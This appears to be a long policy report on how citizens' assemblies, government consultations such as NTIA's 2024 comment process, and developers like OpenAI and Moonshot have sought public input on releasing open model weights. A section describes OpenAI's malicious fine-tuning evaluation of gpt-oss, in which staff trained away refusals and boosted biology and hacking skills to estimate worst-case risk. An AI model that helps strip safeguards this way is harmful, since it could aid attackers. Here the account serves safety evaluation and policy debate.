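Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of launching it. Organizers can't send out invitations to an assembly in that time. The Swiss assembly's final report appeared three months after its last session.

An assembly should therefore judge a standing rule for future models rather than a particular release. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, setting limits for officials in advance, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions kept to them. It also argues that they are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities takes both as well.

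*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a system that an assembly could take as its starting point. Developers would share models in tiers, and how open a model may be would depend on demonstrated safety and on the risk in context. Members might consider a simple version:

> A company may publish a model's weights if independent testers find that the model adds little to the harm people can already do with other open models. Otherwise it may offer the model only through its own servers, and may apply again after six months.

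The members still have to answer questions that are not purely technical: which harms count, who the testers are, how much is "little", and whether large benefits can make up for some added risk.

Whether the rule restrains anything could depend on which open models it uses for comparison. Suppose testers score models on a hacking test, and the rule allows a model to score up to 5 points more than the best model already open. If four companies in turn each publish a model that scores 4 points more than the last, all four pass, and the best open model ends up scoring 16 points more than before. If the rule instead compares each model with those that were open on a fixed date before these releases, the second model fails because it scores 8 points more than the best of them. But a fixed date can stop making sense once foreign developers have published something stronger, because a company would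 then have to withhold a model that adds no new danger. Members could choose a fixed date and have it reviewed every year.

The rule also needs an end date, perhaps two years away, and a way to recall the assembly early if testers find a kind of danger it never discussed.

Some organisers would rather make participation faster. Luciano (2023), in *Collective intelligence and AI governance*, reports that Flynn Devine of Recursive Public wants participation that can "move at the same pace as technology". The project feeds the results of each discussion into the next so that its conclusions keep up with events. Landemore suggests starting with a worldwide consultation that AI models would run through the chatbots people already use. This could produce a draft within months. People would then improve the draft by deliberating with each other online, and citizens' assemblies could later confirm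 or replace it.

Such a consultation on open weights would create a conflict of interest for its host. OpenAI and Google reach enormous numbers of people through hosted chatbots, and open-weight models compete with those chatbots. Even a scrupulous company would find it hard to convince people that its chatbot had explained the case for its competitors fairly. Landemore acknowledges that the AI models are not neutral instruments and that a few companies control them. Fast consultations look more useful for checking, every few months, whether people still accept a rule that an assembly has made.

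### Explaining misuse without teaching it

Members can't weigh the danger of open weights if they are told only that it is serious. But an assembly's materials are normally public, and a briefing that showed exactly how to strip a model's safeguards, or what the model can contribute to a weapon, could help someone do harm. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* mentions this kind of information hazard as a reason to keep assemblies away from technical incidents.

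Members don't need most of the hazardous detail to decide on a standing rule. They need to know what kind of person could cause the harm, how much the model would help compared with a search engine or an older open model, how likely an attempt is, and what defences exist. From Moonshot's published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, members can learn that the company's precautions had an effect and that much of the ability remains, without learning how to hack.

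The harder problem is that secrecy helps whichever side relies on it. A witness who says "if you had seen what I have seen, you would forbid this" can't be cross-examined. The organisers could show the withheld material, under a confidentiality agreement, to two experts, one chosen by supporters of release and one by critics. The experts would then tell the members whether the public summary is fair and where they disagree, because disagreement about what the evidence shows would mean the danger is less certain than either side would like.

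### People in other countries

A national assembly on open weights, unlike one on a local tax, leaves out many of the people its decision affects, because anyone with an internet connection can get published weights. If a British assembly allows a release, criminals may use the model against people in Kenya, who had no vote. If it forbids the release, Kenyan developers lose a model they might have built on.

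*Democratising AI* recommends drawing participants by lot from every region that a decision affects, or even from the whole world. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out five ways to organise deliberation across borders:

- citizens review the work of AI summits and scientific reports;
- an independent global assembly meets;
- partners hold local dialogues in many countries, following a common plan;
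- large numbers of people deliberate on digital platforms;
- an expert body pays existing assemblies to take up questions about AI.

Local dialogues with a common plan seem the best fit for open release. Assemblies in several countries could judge the same draft rule with the same core briefing, and the results would show where people agree. There is good reason to expect differences, since in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment people in the UK clearly preferred AI rules that put safety before innovation, while people in China and India had hardly any preference. Separate assemblies would expose such differences, which a global assembly would average over. Under the plan Davies describes in *OpenGovHub discussion*, each partner would also press for change in its own country, which suits a decision that depends on where the developer is based.

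Cost is a serious constraint. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), in its *2024 Annual Report*, puts the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1 million to $2 million and that of a global assembly at more than $10 million. CIP ran its first Global Dialogue, with 1,200 people in 68 countries, for between a tenth and a hundredth of the usual cost. According to CIP's *Global Dialogues*, companies, governments and civil society groups can submit questions, so one of them could ask people in dozens of countries about open release before anyone pays for an assembly.

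A government that can afford only a national assembly can still invite witnesses from abroad and ask members to say separately what they think is best for their own country and fair to others. It should then present the result as advice on what its own companies may do, because the members have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries. The organizers should explain this limit when they brief the members.

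### Does deliberation change minds, and who changes them?

There is some evidence that deliberation changes people's views of AI, but no evidence about its effect on views of open release. At the end of the Swiss assembly, 39 of the 40 members filled in a questionnaire, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before, a shift the EPFL AI Center describes as statistically significant. But there was no comparison group, and members may have felt more favourable because they had just spent four enjoyable days at an AI centre, not because of the arguments they heard. A more favourable view of AI also doesn't imply a more favourable view of open weights, since someone who has come to trust hosted chatbots might see less need for open models.

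Recursive Public found less agreement on a narrow question than on a broad one. On the broad question of priorities, at least 70 percent of voters agreed on 307 of 389 statements. The young people's group, which discussed whether AI should adapt its answers to local culture and law on matters such as women's rights, reached 70 percent agreement on only 2 of 51 statements. Devine and colleagues take this as a sign that consensus may break down when people face specific decisions. That is plausible, and a rule on release would be a specific decision. But the Taiwanese group reached 70 percent agreement on 43 of 75 statements on the same narrow question, so who is in the group and how they word their statements evidently matter a great deal too.

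Critics of assemblies object that organisers can steer the result through the briefing. The objection is reasonable in the Swiss case, where the EPFL AI Center organised the assembly and helped to fund it. One of the Center's professors gave the opening lecture, which covered open models and Swiss initiatives. The members then recommended public funding for Apertus and for research at EPFL, among other places. Few of them had probably heard of Apertus before they arrived.

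In the organisers' defence, a separate association, Demoscan, designed and ran the sessions, and members gave EPFL's neutrality an average of 9.8 on a scale with a maximum of 11. That rating is weak evidence, because people can't easily notice an argument nobody presented to them. The other proposals are a better defence. Members also wanted to tax providers whose AI destroys jobs, let authors refuse the use of their work by AI, and fund sports clubs as a counterweight to an "all-AI" world, proposals that an AI research centre would probably not have chosen. The lecture may have put one name into one proposal without determining what the assembly wanted overall.

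CIP's exercise with OpenAI also suggests that people who can add to the agenda do not simply endorse what the organisers put in front of them. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote 44, yet the five highest-ranked statements all came from participants. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 330. Some of this result may be due to statements that were added late and collected fewer votes, which makes their scores less reliable.

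An assembly on open release would face more pressure than either of these, because companies have a lot of money at stake. *Democratic Inputs to AI* and Meta's forums show that developers are willing to pay for public deliberation, and *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) attributes most of the recent wave of such work to OpenAI's funding call. Neither a developer that wants to publish its weights nor a competitor that sells only hosted models should choose the assembly's witnesses. CIP recommends that companies work through third-party organisations under written agreements that protect those organisations' independence.

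Organisers can also test directly for steering. They could draw 100 members, divide them at random into two assemblies of 50, and let supporters of release write one briefing and critics the other, with the same agreed facts in both. If 70 percent of one assembly and 45 percent of the other accept the draft rule, the 25-point gap is larger than the roughly 19 points that chance could explain, and the briefing has probably influenced the outcome. If both accept it by similar majorities, the objection is much weaker. Discussion develops differently in each assembly, so a single pair can't settle the matter. Several smaller groups for each briefing would be better, and the organisers could then report how many groups accepted the rule under each one.

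## What governments asked the public about open weights, and what they did with the answers

The best-documented government consultation on open weights took place in the United States in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, invited public comments and received 332. In July it advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. Most commenters favoured open models, whereas voters in AIPI's 2023 poll had opposed open release by two to one. These results are compatible because the commenters were not a sample of voters.

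### The questions NTIA asked

President Biden started the process with an executive order on 30 October 2023. In one section, he directed the Commerce Department, which includes NTIA, to seek views on open weights from "the private sector, academia, civil society, and other stakeholders" and then report to the president. Ordinary people were not the main audience, though they could count as "other stakeholders."

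NTIA published its questions on 26 February 2024 and gave the public 30 days, until 27 March, to respond. The notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, has nine numbered questions and 39 sub-questions. They cover what "open" should mean, how the risks and benefits compare with those of closed models, technical safeguards, law and business, regulation, and how to plan when the technology keeps changing.

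Many of the questions assume specialist knowledge. For example, NTIA asked whether 10²⁶ computing operations in training is a useful threshold for risk, and whether conflicting open licences make it hard to combine AI components. A few questions need no expertise, such as whether companies should tell people when they are using an open model, or whether some people should not have access to one. But these appear on pages 15 and 16 of a 17-page document, so few members of the public probably read that far.

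NTIA never asked for a yes or no on restricting open weights. Its closest question was what role the government should play in "supporting or restricting the availability of foundation model weights". An open-ended question was sensible if NTIA wanted reasons and proposals, but it makes the answers hard to count.

The introduction to the notice also gave three paragraphs to the benefits of open models and then one to the risks. This probably biased the responses less than it would have in a poll, since most commenters had already made up their minds.

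### Thirty days and a few meetings

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a large business lobby, complained in its submission that the comment period was too short. It had joined other associations in asking for an extension, but NTIA kept to its deadline. A hospital or small charity that hears of the notice in its third week may not be able to respond in time, though a lobby with policy staff can write a submission in a month.

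News of a consultation also tends to reach people who already follow the subject. For instance, *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models* shared the notice with readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom worry about dangerous AI.

NTIA's report mentions two public events but does not name them in its main account. The first was probably the launch that NTIA (2023) announced for 13 December 2023 at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington. People could attend in person or watch online, according to CDT's transcript, *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process on Widely Available AI Foundation Model* (2024). The second was probably a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a security think tank, on 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed. CSIS published the transcript as *Surveying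 the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024).

Other meetings were by invitation. The Open Source Initiative's *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models for AI* describes a two-hour listening session for nonprofits, one of a series. The Commerce Secretary also held a meeting on open models. An account reposted by EACCNY, a New York business chamber, lists 12 organisations at that meeting, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND.

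A well-placed group like CDT can be heard in many ways. It hosted the launch, organised the listening session for nonprofits, attended the Secretary's meeting, drafted a joint letter with Mozilla and sent a long comment of its own. None of this is improper, and CDT knows the subject well. But a count of comments would include at most two from CDT and miss the rest of its involvement.

### Who wrote in

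NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments and repeated the figure in its July report. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, gives 362. Neither explains the difference. The higher figure may include late or duplicate submissions, because the government's website can record more comments as received than it posts. The extra 30 comments would be too few to reverse a lopsided result.

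No breakdown of all the comments by type of author seems to exist, so the share from private individuals is unknown. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises 31 of them, which can be sorted roughly as follows:

| Kind of commenter | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 12 | Meta, Google, Uber |
| Trade bodies and industry alliances | 8 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, BSA |
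| Think tanks | 5 | R Street Institute, The Future Society |
| Public-interest and campaign groups | 4 | Access Now, Wikimedia Foundation |
| Research groups | 2 | Stanford and Princeton researchers, EleutherAI |
| Private individuals | 0 | None |

Twenty of the 31 comments come from business. According to the summaries, none of the 31 asked for a ban on open release. The Future Society came closest to favouring restrictions, since it wanted official risk categories, including "unacceptable-risk", with thresholds and safety measures attached. The Open Source Initiative promotes openness, and it picked comments it found compelling and looked only at organisations, so the sample shows what kinds of organisation took part but not how opinion divided across all the comments.

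Comments also represent very different numbers of people. SIIA (2024), a trade body for software and information companies, sent one comment on behalf of its many members. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the Open Source Initiative each signed the joint letter by Mozilla and CDT and then sent its own comment.

### How many were for and against

Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* is the only known analysis of all 332 comments, which total more than half a million words. Dean Ball, the policy writer who conducted it, gave the full set to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and, in batches, to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Both models estimated that about 80 percent of the comments broadly favoured open models. Ball did not check the results by hand, and his own impression was closer to 70 percent. He had filed a comment himself and favours openness.

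Even if the 80 percent is accurate, it overstates opposition to restrictions. Ball reports that many of the supporters thought the most advanced models should be closed at first, with similar models becoming open after a lag. Someone who wanted the government to enforce such a lag would support open models in general but also want the newest ones restricted. Almost all the organisations that wanted bans or severe limits were nonprofits focused on AI safety.

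One group that wanted limits, the Center for AI Policy, urged the government in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) to "prevent the model weights of high-risk AI models" from becoming widely available. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that opposed such limits, compared them to past attempts to control encryption. It argued that limits would fail to reduce the risk and "would slow innovation, reduce competition, and decrease U.S. competitiveness".

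Reading a random sample of the comments would give a more reliable figure than the two AI models' estimates. If someone read 100 of the 332 and found 80 percent in favour, the margin of error would be about 7 points:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100) × √((332 − 100)/(332 − 1)) ≈ 0.066

The second square root narrows the margin because the 100 comments would be a large part of the whole set. The reader should first write down what counts as favouring restriction, then have a second person classify the same comments to see how often the two agree.

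### Why the count doesn't measure opinion

A careful count would still describe only the people who wrote. NTIA received about one comment for every 800,000 American adults, so a small difference in who bothers to write can turn the result round. Suppose the whole public were divided like the voters in AIPI's poll, with 23 percent in favour and 47 percent against. Supporters would make up 80 percent of commenters if they were about eight times as likely as opponents to write:

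(80/20) ÷ (23/47) ≈ 8.2

If 70 percent of the comments were favourable, a ratio of about five would be enough.

Differences of that size are plausible. A company whose product runs on an open-weight model could lose its business to a ban, and it has staff who can explain this to an agency. Someone with a vague worry about criminals using AI has far less reason to read 17 pages and write a reply. The calculation shows that the comments can be favourable even if the public is not. It is only an illustration, since many comments came from organisations, which polls don't survey, and it doesn't show that AIPI's figures are right.

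### From the comments to the report

NTIA says it based its July 2024 report largely on the feedback it received. It used the comments as sources of evidence and objections, and did not count how many took each side. The endnotes often quote commenters by name, with opposing views next to each other.

The endnote on how far open models lag behind closed ones, for example, records differing estimates. The Center for AI Policy put the gap at about 18 months, while the health-technology company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said an open model had once taken 28 months to approach a leading closed one, but more recently eight to ten. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate. Withers (2024) suggested in a separate submission, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag.

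NTIA recommended that the government track this gap, which it called the "policymaking runway", because restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model. By Raschka's measure, the gap was 93 days in December 2026, shorter than any of these estimates. Expert comments go out of date too, so the advice to keep measuring the gap has held up better than most of the estimates.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported that within a month of the release of Evo, an open model that works with DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect people. It pointed out that a developer who leaves a dangerous ability out of an open model can't be sure it will stay out. It advised preparing export controls but not imposing them yet. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024)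 also describes a legal objection from G.S. Hans, a professor at Cornell, who warned that AI companies might challenge such controls as a violation of free speech, relying on an old case about exporting computer code. NTIA cited Hans and a legal scholar who disagreed, and concluded that any restriction would need constitutional analysis.

The comments' influence on the report's main method is harder to judge. NTIA assessed open weights by marginal risk, the danger they add beyond closed models, search engines and open models already in circulation. It said commenters generally agreed with this approach, and cited 17 of them. But NTIA had already asked people in its notice to compare open models with closed ones and with other software. In a talk on 21 March, *National Security and Open Weight Models*, Davidson (2024), then head of NTIA, said the agency had already learned the importance of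 marginal risk. The comments may have made NTIA more confident in the idea, but it was clearly in place before the comment deadline.

In its report, NTIA considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them, or accept and promote them, and it chose monitoring. It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. This position is close to what Johns Hopkins had proposed. The Center for AI Policy, which had asked for limits as well as better monitoring and forecasting, also got part of what it wanted. NTIA could have reached the same position without either comment, so the similarities don't prove that the comments influenced it.

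NTIA described monitoring as choosing warning signs in advance and deciding what the government might do if they appeared. For weapons, it sketched two signs: how much education a person would need to build the weapon with a model's help, and how hard it would be to get the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon using materials sold without legal restrictions, the government should consider limiting certain models or the materials. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

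Public Knowledge, a campaign group that had defended open models in its comment, welcomed the report and credited the comment process. Praise from a group that got the result it wanted is weak evidence that the process was fair. The evidence would be stronger if a group that had asked for restrictions said that NTIA had understood and answered its argument.

### What became of the advice

The advice never became law. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that NTIA had been working under. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but not open-weight models. The public could comment on the rule only after it was issued, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

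NTIA's recommendation not to restrict open weights has held, at least for American models, but its recommendations on monitoring have been followed less closely. NTIA wanted the government to set criteria for which models need testing before their developers publish the weights, and to make the results public where possible. The guidelines of August 2026 instead exempt American open models. NTIA also wanted closed models tested, because open models tend to gain the same abilities later. The guidelines keep that part of its plan in a weaker form, through voluntary tests.

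### Later consultations

In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on a national AI Action Plan. Open-source development was one of many topics listed, along with data centres, energy, chips and cybersecurity. The White House received more than 10,000 comments by the 15 March deadline, about thirty times as many as NTIA received. The total doesn't measure interest in open weights, however, because a commenter could write only about copyright or electricity.

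The plan, published in July 2025, called for government support for open-source and open-weight models and left release decisions to developers. It did not respond to the comments, so readers can't tell which arguments changed anything. Arguments from the NTIA comments may also have reached the plan through Dean Ball, who had analysed those comments, joined the White House in 2025 and helped draft the plan.

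The European Commission asked a narrower question. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. In April and May 2025 the Commission held a four-week consultation on guidelines for applying the rules on general-purpose models, including this exemption. The guidelines followed in July. Because legislators had already settled the exemption and its limit, respondents could influence only the details, such as which licences count as open or whether a developer may charge money.

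Britain, Canada, Australia and India have consulted on AI policy in general, and American states often hold hearings on AI bills. Anyone citing one of these as evidence about open weights needs to check that the government asked about them. A summary that says respondents "supported innovation" or "wanted safeguards" should be read with the same caution as a poll on AI regulation.

The ban or limits that the Trump administration considered in July 2026 would have affected open models most, but it is unclear whether the administration invited public comments on them. Nvidia's open letter was no substitute for a consultation, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and people can't express partial agreement by signing an open letter. Outsiders couldn't comment on the text behind the August guidelines, which was still unpublished in October.

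### How to judge a consultation

How much the public's replies could change depended on what the government had left undecided. NTIA consulted before it had made a recommendation, so the replies could affect any part of it. By the time the European Commission consulted, it could change only the details. A consultation after the decision may still catch mistakes, but it doesn't give people a say in whether to adopt the policy.

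Anyone could legally respond to NTIA's notice, but in practice the time allowed and the language suited people who write policy submissions for a living. A good notice on open weights would include, alongside the technical version, a one-page version with three or four questions that a hospital manager or teacher could answer. It would also reach people through organisations they already belong to.

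An agency that publishes comments should include a table of who sent them, separating individuals from organisations. It should also explain how it handled form letters, which are near-identical comments that a campaign writes for its supporters to send. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42.3 million comments on proposed US regulations from 2016 to 2026. A single 2017 proceeding on internet rules had drawn 25 million comments, many from mass campaigns, so the researchers grouped near-identical comments and treated each group as one.

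The share of comments that can be matched to a reply from the agency depends heavily on how comments are counted. Spangher and colleagues could match only about 18 percent of all comments, but when they counted groups of comments instead, the share was between 27 and 87 percent, depending on the agency. An agency looking for arguments should read ten thousand copies of a letter once, because they contain one argument. But counting them as one hides that they may come from ten thousand people who care, so the fairest solution is to publish both figures.

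Form letters may soon be harder to spot, because people now use AI models to draft comments. A campaign could give each supporter a differently worded letter, and software that looks for matching text would fail to link them. The letters might still resemble one another in substance. When Spangher and colleagues had AI models comment on proposed rules, only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched points that real people had made. The models' comments were also vaguer, cited less evidence and included little personal experience.

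Finally, readers can check whether the agency answered the arguments. When agencies make binding rules, American courts require them to respond to significant comments. In the replies that Spangher and colleagues studied, agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they addressed, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. Their final rules sometimes borrowed commenters' wording. NTIA had no duty to respond because it was gathering advice rather than making a rule, so its endnotes went further than the law required. But someone who had argued for restrictions would have to search hundreds of notes to find out whether NTIA had considered their argument.

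About 30 percent of the comments in the larger study showed specialised knowledge, and consultations are most useful for gathering it. A poll would not have turned up the virus data or the old case on exporting code. A government that also wants to know what the public thinks could brief people on the best arguments from each side of a consultation and then poll them.

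## How far developers have consulted anyone before opening a model

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it asked developers what kind of model they wanted and asked safety experts whether its tests were sound. Searches in December 2026 found no sign that OpenAI asked anyone outside the company whether to publish the weights, or that Moonshot consulted anyone before publishing the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. Either company may have consulted people without disclosing it.

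### What OpenAI asked developers

At the start of 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided whether to release model weights. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in reply to a question on Reddit that the company was discussing it and had been "on the wrong side of history", but added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first put a question to the public on 18 February 2025, in a poll on X. He asked which would be "more useful" as OpenAI's next open-source project, a fairly small model at the level of o3-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper reasoning models, or "the best phone-sized model we can do". The o3-mini option was ahead with about 12 hours of voting left, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025). On the scale of informing, consulting and sharing the decision, this was a consultation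 about which model to open. The poll had no option for people who opposed opening either.

Even a poll on X about whether to release would have shown little about the public. An executive's posts mostly reach people who follow AI, and nobody knows the voters' age, education or country, so their answers can't be weighted to match a population. One person can also vote from several accounts. As with the comments to NTIA, a difference in who takes part can decide the result. If the public is evenly split but supporters of release are three times as likely to see the poll and vote, release gets 75 percent of the vote, whether 1,000 people take part or 100,000. The usual margin of error doesn't account for this bias, so with 100,000 votes it would be 0.3 points even though the result is off by 25 points.

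On 31 March, when it was already planning the release, OpenAI put a form on its website called *Open model feedback*. In the introduction, the company announced its first open language model since GPT-2 and invited input to make it "as useful as possible". According to *Developers Wanted* (Crouse, 2025), the form asked which open models people had used, what they would like to see in OpenAI's model and what they would use it for. It also asked for a link to their profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI said it welcomed "the broader community", but people who didn't work with AI models, such as most nurses and teachers, would have had little to enter.

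The form was also an application to attend feedback sessions, where developers could later try early prototypes. Altman planned the first session for San Francisco and others for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. At one developer forum, someone suggested letting the open model pass difficult questions to OpenAI's hosted models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI wants its ‘open’ AI model to call models in the cloud* (2025). The idea gained support inside the company, which stood to earn money from it. But OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), does not list it among the finished models' features. The company had also worked with early partners AI Sweden, Orange and Snowflake to learn how organisations would use the models.

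Customers may have had some influence on OpenAI's decision to release an open model. In *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, the AI researcher natolambert (2025) quotes the company's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, as saying it was doing so mainly because developers, businesses and government customers had asked. These groups had a reason to ask. A bank that wants to keep its data on its own servers, for example, can tell OpenAI's sales staff, who are unlikely to hear from people whom criminals might defraud with the model.

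OpenAI had commercial reasons too. Fortune (2025) quoted Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, who thought an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its other hosted services.

The X poll had no obvious effect on the result. OpenAI published two models, and the smaller one performs about as well as o3-mini on common tests, which fits the option that was leading in the poll. But natolambert had predicted a similar model for commercial reasons. He expected a reasoning model with about 30 billion weights and a permissive licence, because a model that was too big would compete with OpenAI's hosted ones and a restrictive licence would put users off. The smaller gpt-oss model is close to that prediction, with 21 billion weights and a permissive licence, so OpenAI might well have built it without asking anyone.

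### What OpenAI asked safety experts

The outside safety reviewers had more visible influence. They examined how OpenAI had estimated the harm an attacker could do by retraining gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI staff rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking contests, assuming an attacker might have a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Wallace and colleagues note that the developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released model refused. Those refusal rates reveal little about a model whose safeguards someone has removed.

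The reviewers were METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training, and could question the authors for an hour. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones. For example, it strengthened the simulated attack by adding training data on debugging laboratory procedures, and it added a new test of that skill.

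OpenAI also published the three urgent recommendations it had rejected and explained why. One was to stop counting the ProtocolQA test towards its danger threshold, because the test imperfectly reflects real laboratory problems. The retrained model had scored below human experts on ProtocolQA, so dropping the test would have removed one reason for rating it as safe enough. OpenAI replied that dropping the test would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were "out of scope for this release". The model also fell short on the new test, so the rating might have stayed the same without ProtocolQA.

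This was a proper consultation about method, because the reviewers changed the tests and outsiders can see which advice OpenAI refused. OpenAI kept the next step internal, with its own Safety Advisory Group judging that even the retrained model stayed below the level the company calls "High" capability in biology and hacking.

OpenAI also wanted to know how much danger gpt-oss would add to that of existing open models. SecureBio ran its own tests and found that the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, when both could browse the web. After SecureBio had finished, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI did the final comparison, with these two models, itself and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The two Chinese companies' releases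 had made it easier for OpenAI to justify its own.

Wallace and colleagues accept that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". Expertise in testing does not settle whether the benefits justify that increase, because that is a question of values. OpenAI says the reviewers' task was to check its method, so their 22 recommendations do not amount to approval of the release.

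### The delays, and what came after release

OpenAI postponed the release twice. In June 2025 Altman said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, 2025). In July, a week before the new date, he announced more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model later (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). The reviewers' advice may have contributed to the second delay, since OpenAI ran new analyses in response to it, but that is a guess. Both announcements informed the public without consulting it.

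The July delay suggests that the decision to release was not final. OpenAI later said that its test results had informed the decision, so bad results could presumably have stopped the release. Public views on whether to release could therefore still have affected the decision during the four months between the feedback form and the launch on 5 August.

OpenAI opened a contest on launch day with $500,000 in prizes for people who found new safety problems in the models. The weights were already public, so the findings could improve only later models and other people's defences. OpenAI still accepts suggestions that "may guide future open models" but tells people who send them not to expect a direct response.

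### Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and those of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. Before the July release, the model's page on Hugging Face only informed visitors, through a countdown and a button for receiving an email when the weights were public. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed 230 people waiting.

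The Decoder (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged far behind the best models at hacking in an independent British test. The test isn't evidence that Moonshot consulted anyone, because a tester can examine a hosted model without the developer's invitation.

Moonshot could have asked for outside views on how much hacking ability to remove from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing hacking material from the training data lowered the model's score on the company's own test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cut removed about a sixth of the increase (9.5 of 57.5 points). The release looks restrained compared with the version Moonshot held back, but compared with Kimi K3 it gives anyone who downloads it a large new ability.

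When it launched the model in October, Moonshot explained how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this account frank and unusual for a model launch. But Moonshot had already made the decision, and outsiders had less than two weeks to react before the weights came out. Security researchers and companies that might be attacked were obvious groups to consult earlier, while the training data was still undecided.

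### Developers whose record is still open

This section does not establish whether Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Amazon or the Swiss institutions behind Apertus consulted outsiders about release. The examples of OpenAI and Moonshot don't show that other developers asked no one. Finding out would require searching each model's release notes, documentation and safety policies for whom the developer asked, whether it could still have withheld the weights at that point, and whether it reported the answers.

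Meta has changed its position on open release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a public letter in July 2024 that open release was the best path for both developers and the world. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. An open letter informs the public of a decision or a change of mind without seeking the public's views. Meta had the means to consult people, since it was running deliberative polls on other questions about AI in those years.

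Public institutions paid for Apertus, so Swiss taxpayers have a claim to be heard that OpenAI's users lack. The Swiss citizens' assembly that named Apertus in a funding proposal met in November 2025, two months after the weights came out, so it can't count as a consultation on that release. Its support could still affect whether there are other releases.

### Asking the public how a model should behave

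Keeping weights closed also affects outsiders, such as the small companies and researchers who would have used them. OpenAI largely stopped open releases for some years, and Altman cited security concerns at the time, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. It is not clear whether either company consulted the people who lost access or never had it.

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. In one of the projects, Recursive Public, participants agreed that the "open source community" should help to shape regulation. None of the other projects is known to have come closer to the subject of open release, though their lists of questions might contain something that does.

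Anthropic went further by using the public's answers to train a model. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project with the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot and added their own. The two organisations turned the most widely supported ones into a set of written principles, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's set was an experiment and was not offered as a product.

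The organisers asked participants how a chatbot should behave, not who should have its weights. Their answers matter less if the weights are released, because anyone who has them can train away the principles the public chose, as OpenAI's own staff did with gpt-oss's refusals. People who voted for a chatbot that refuses to help criminals might want to know this before the company releases the weights.

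### Why developers might not ask

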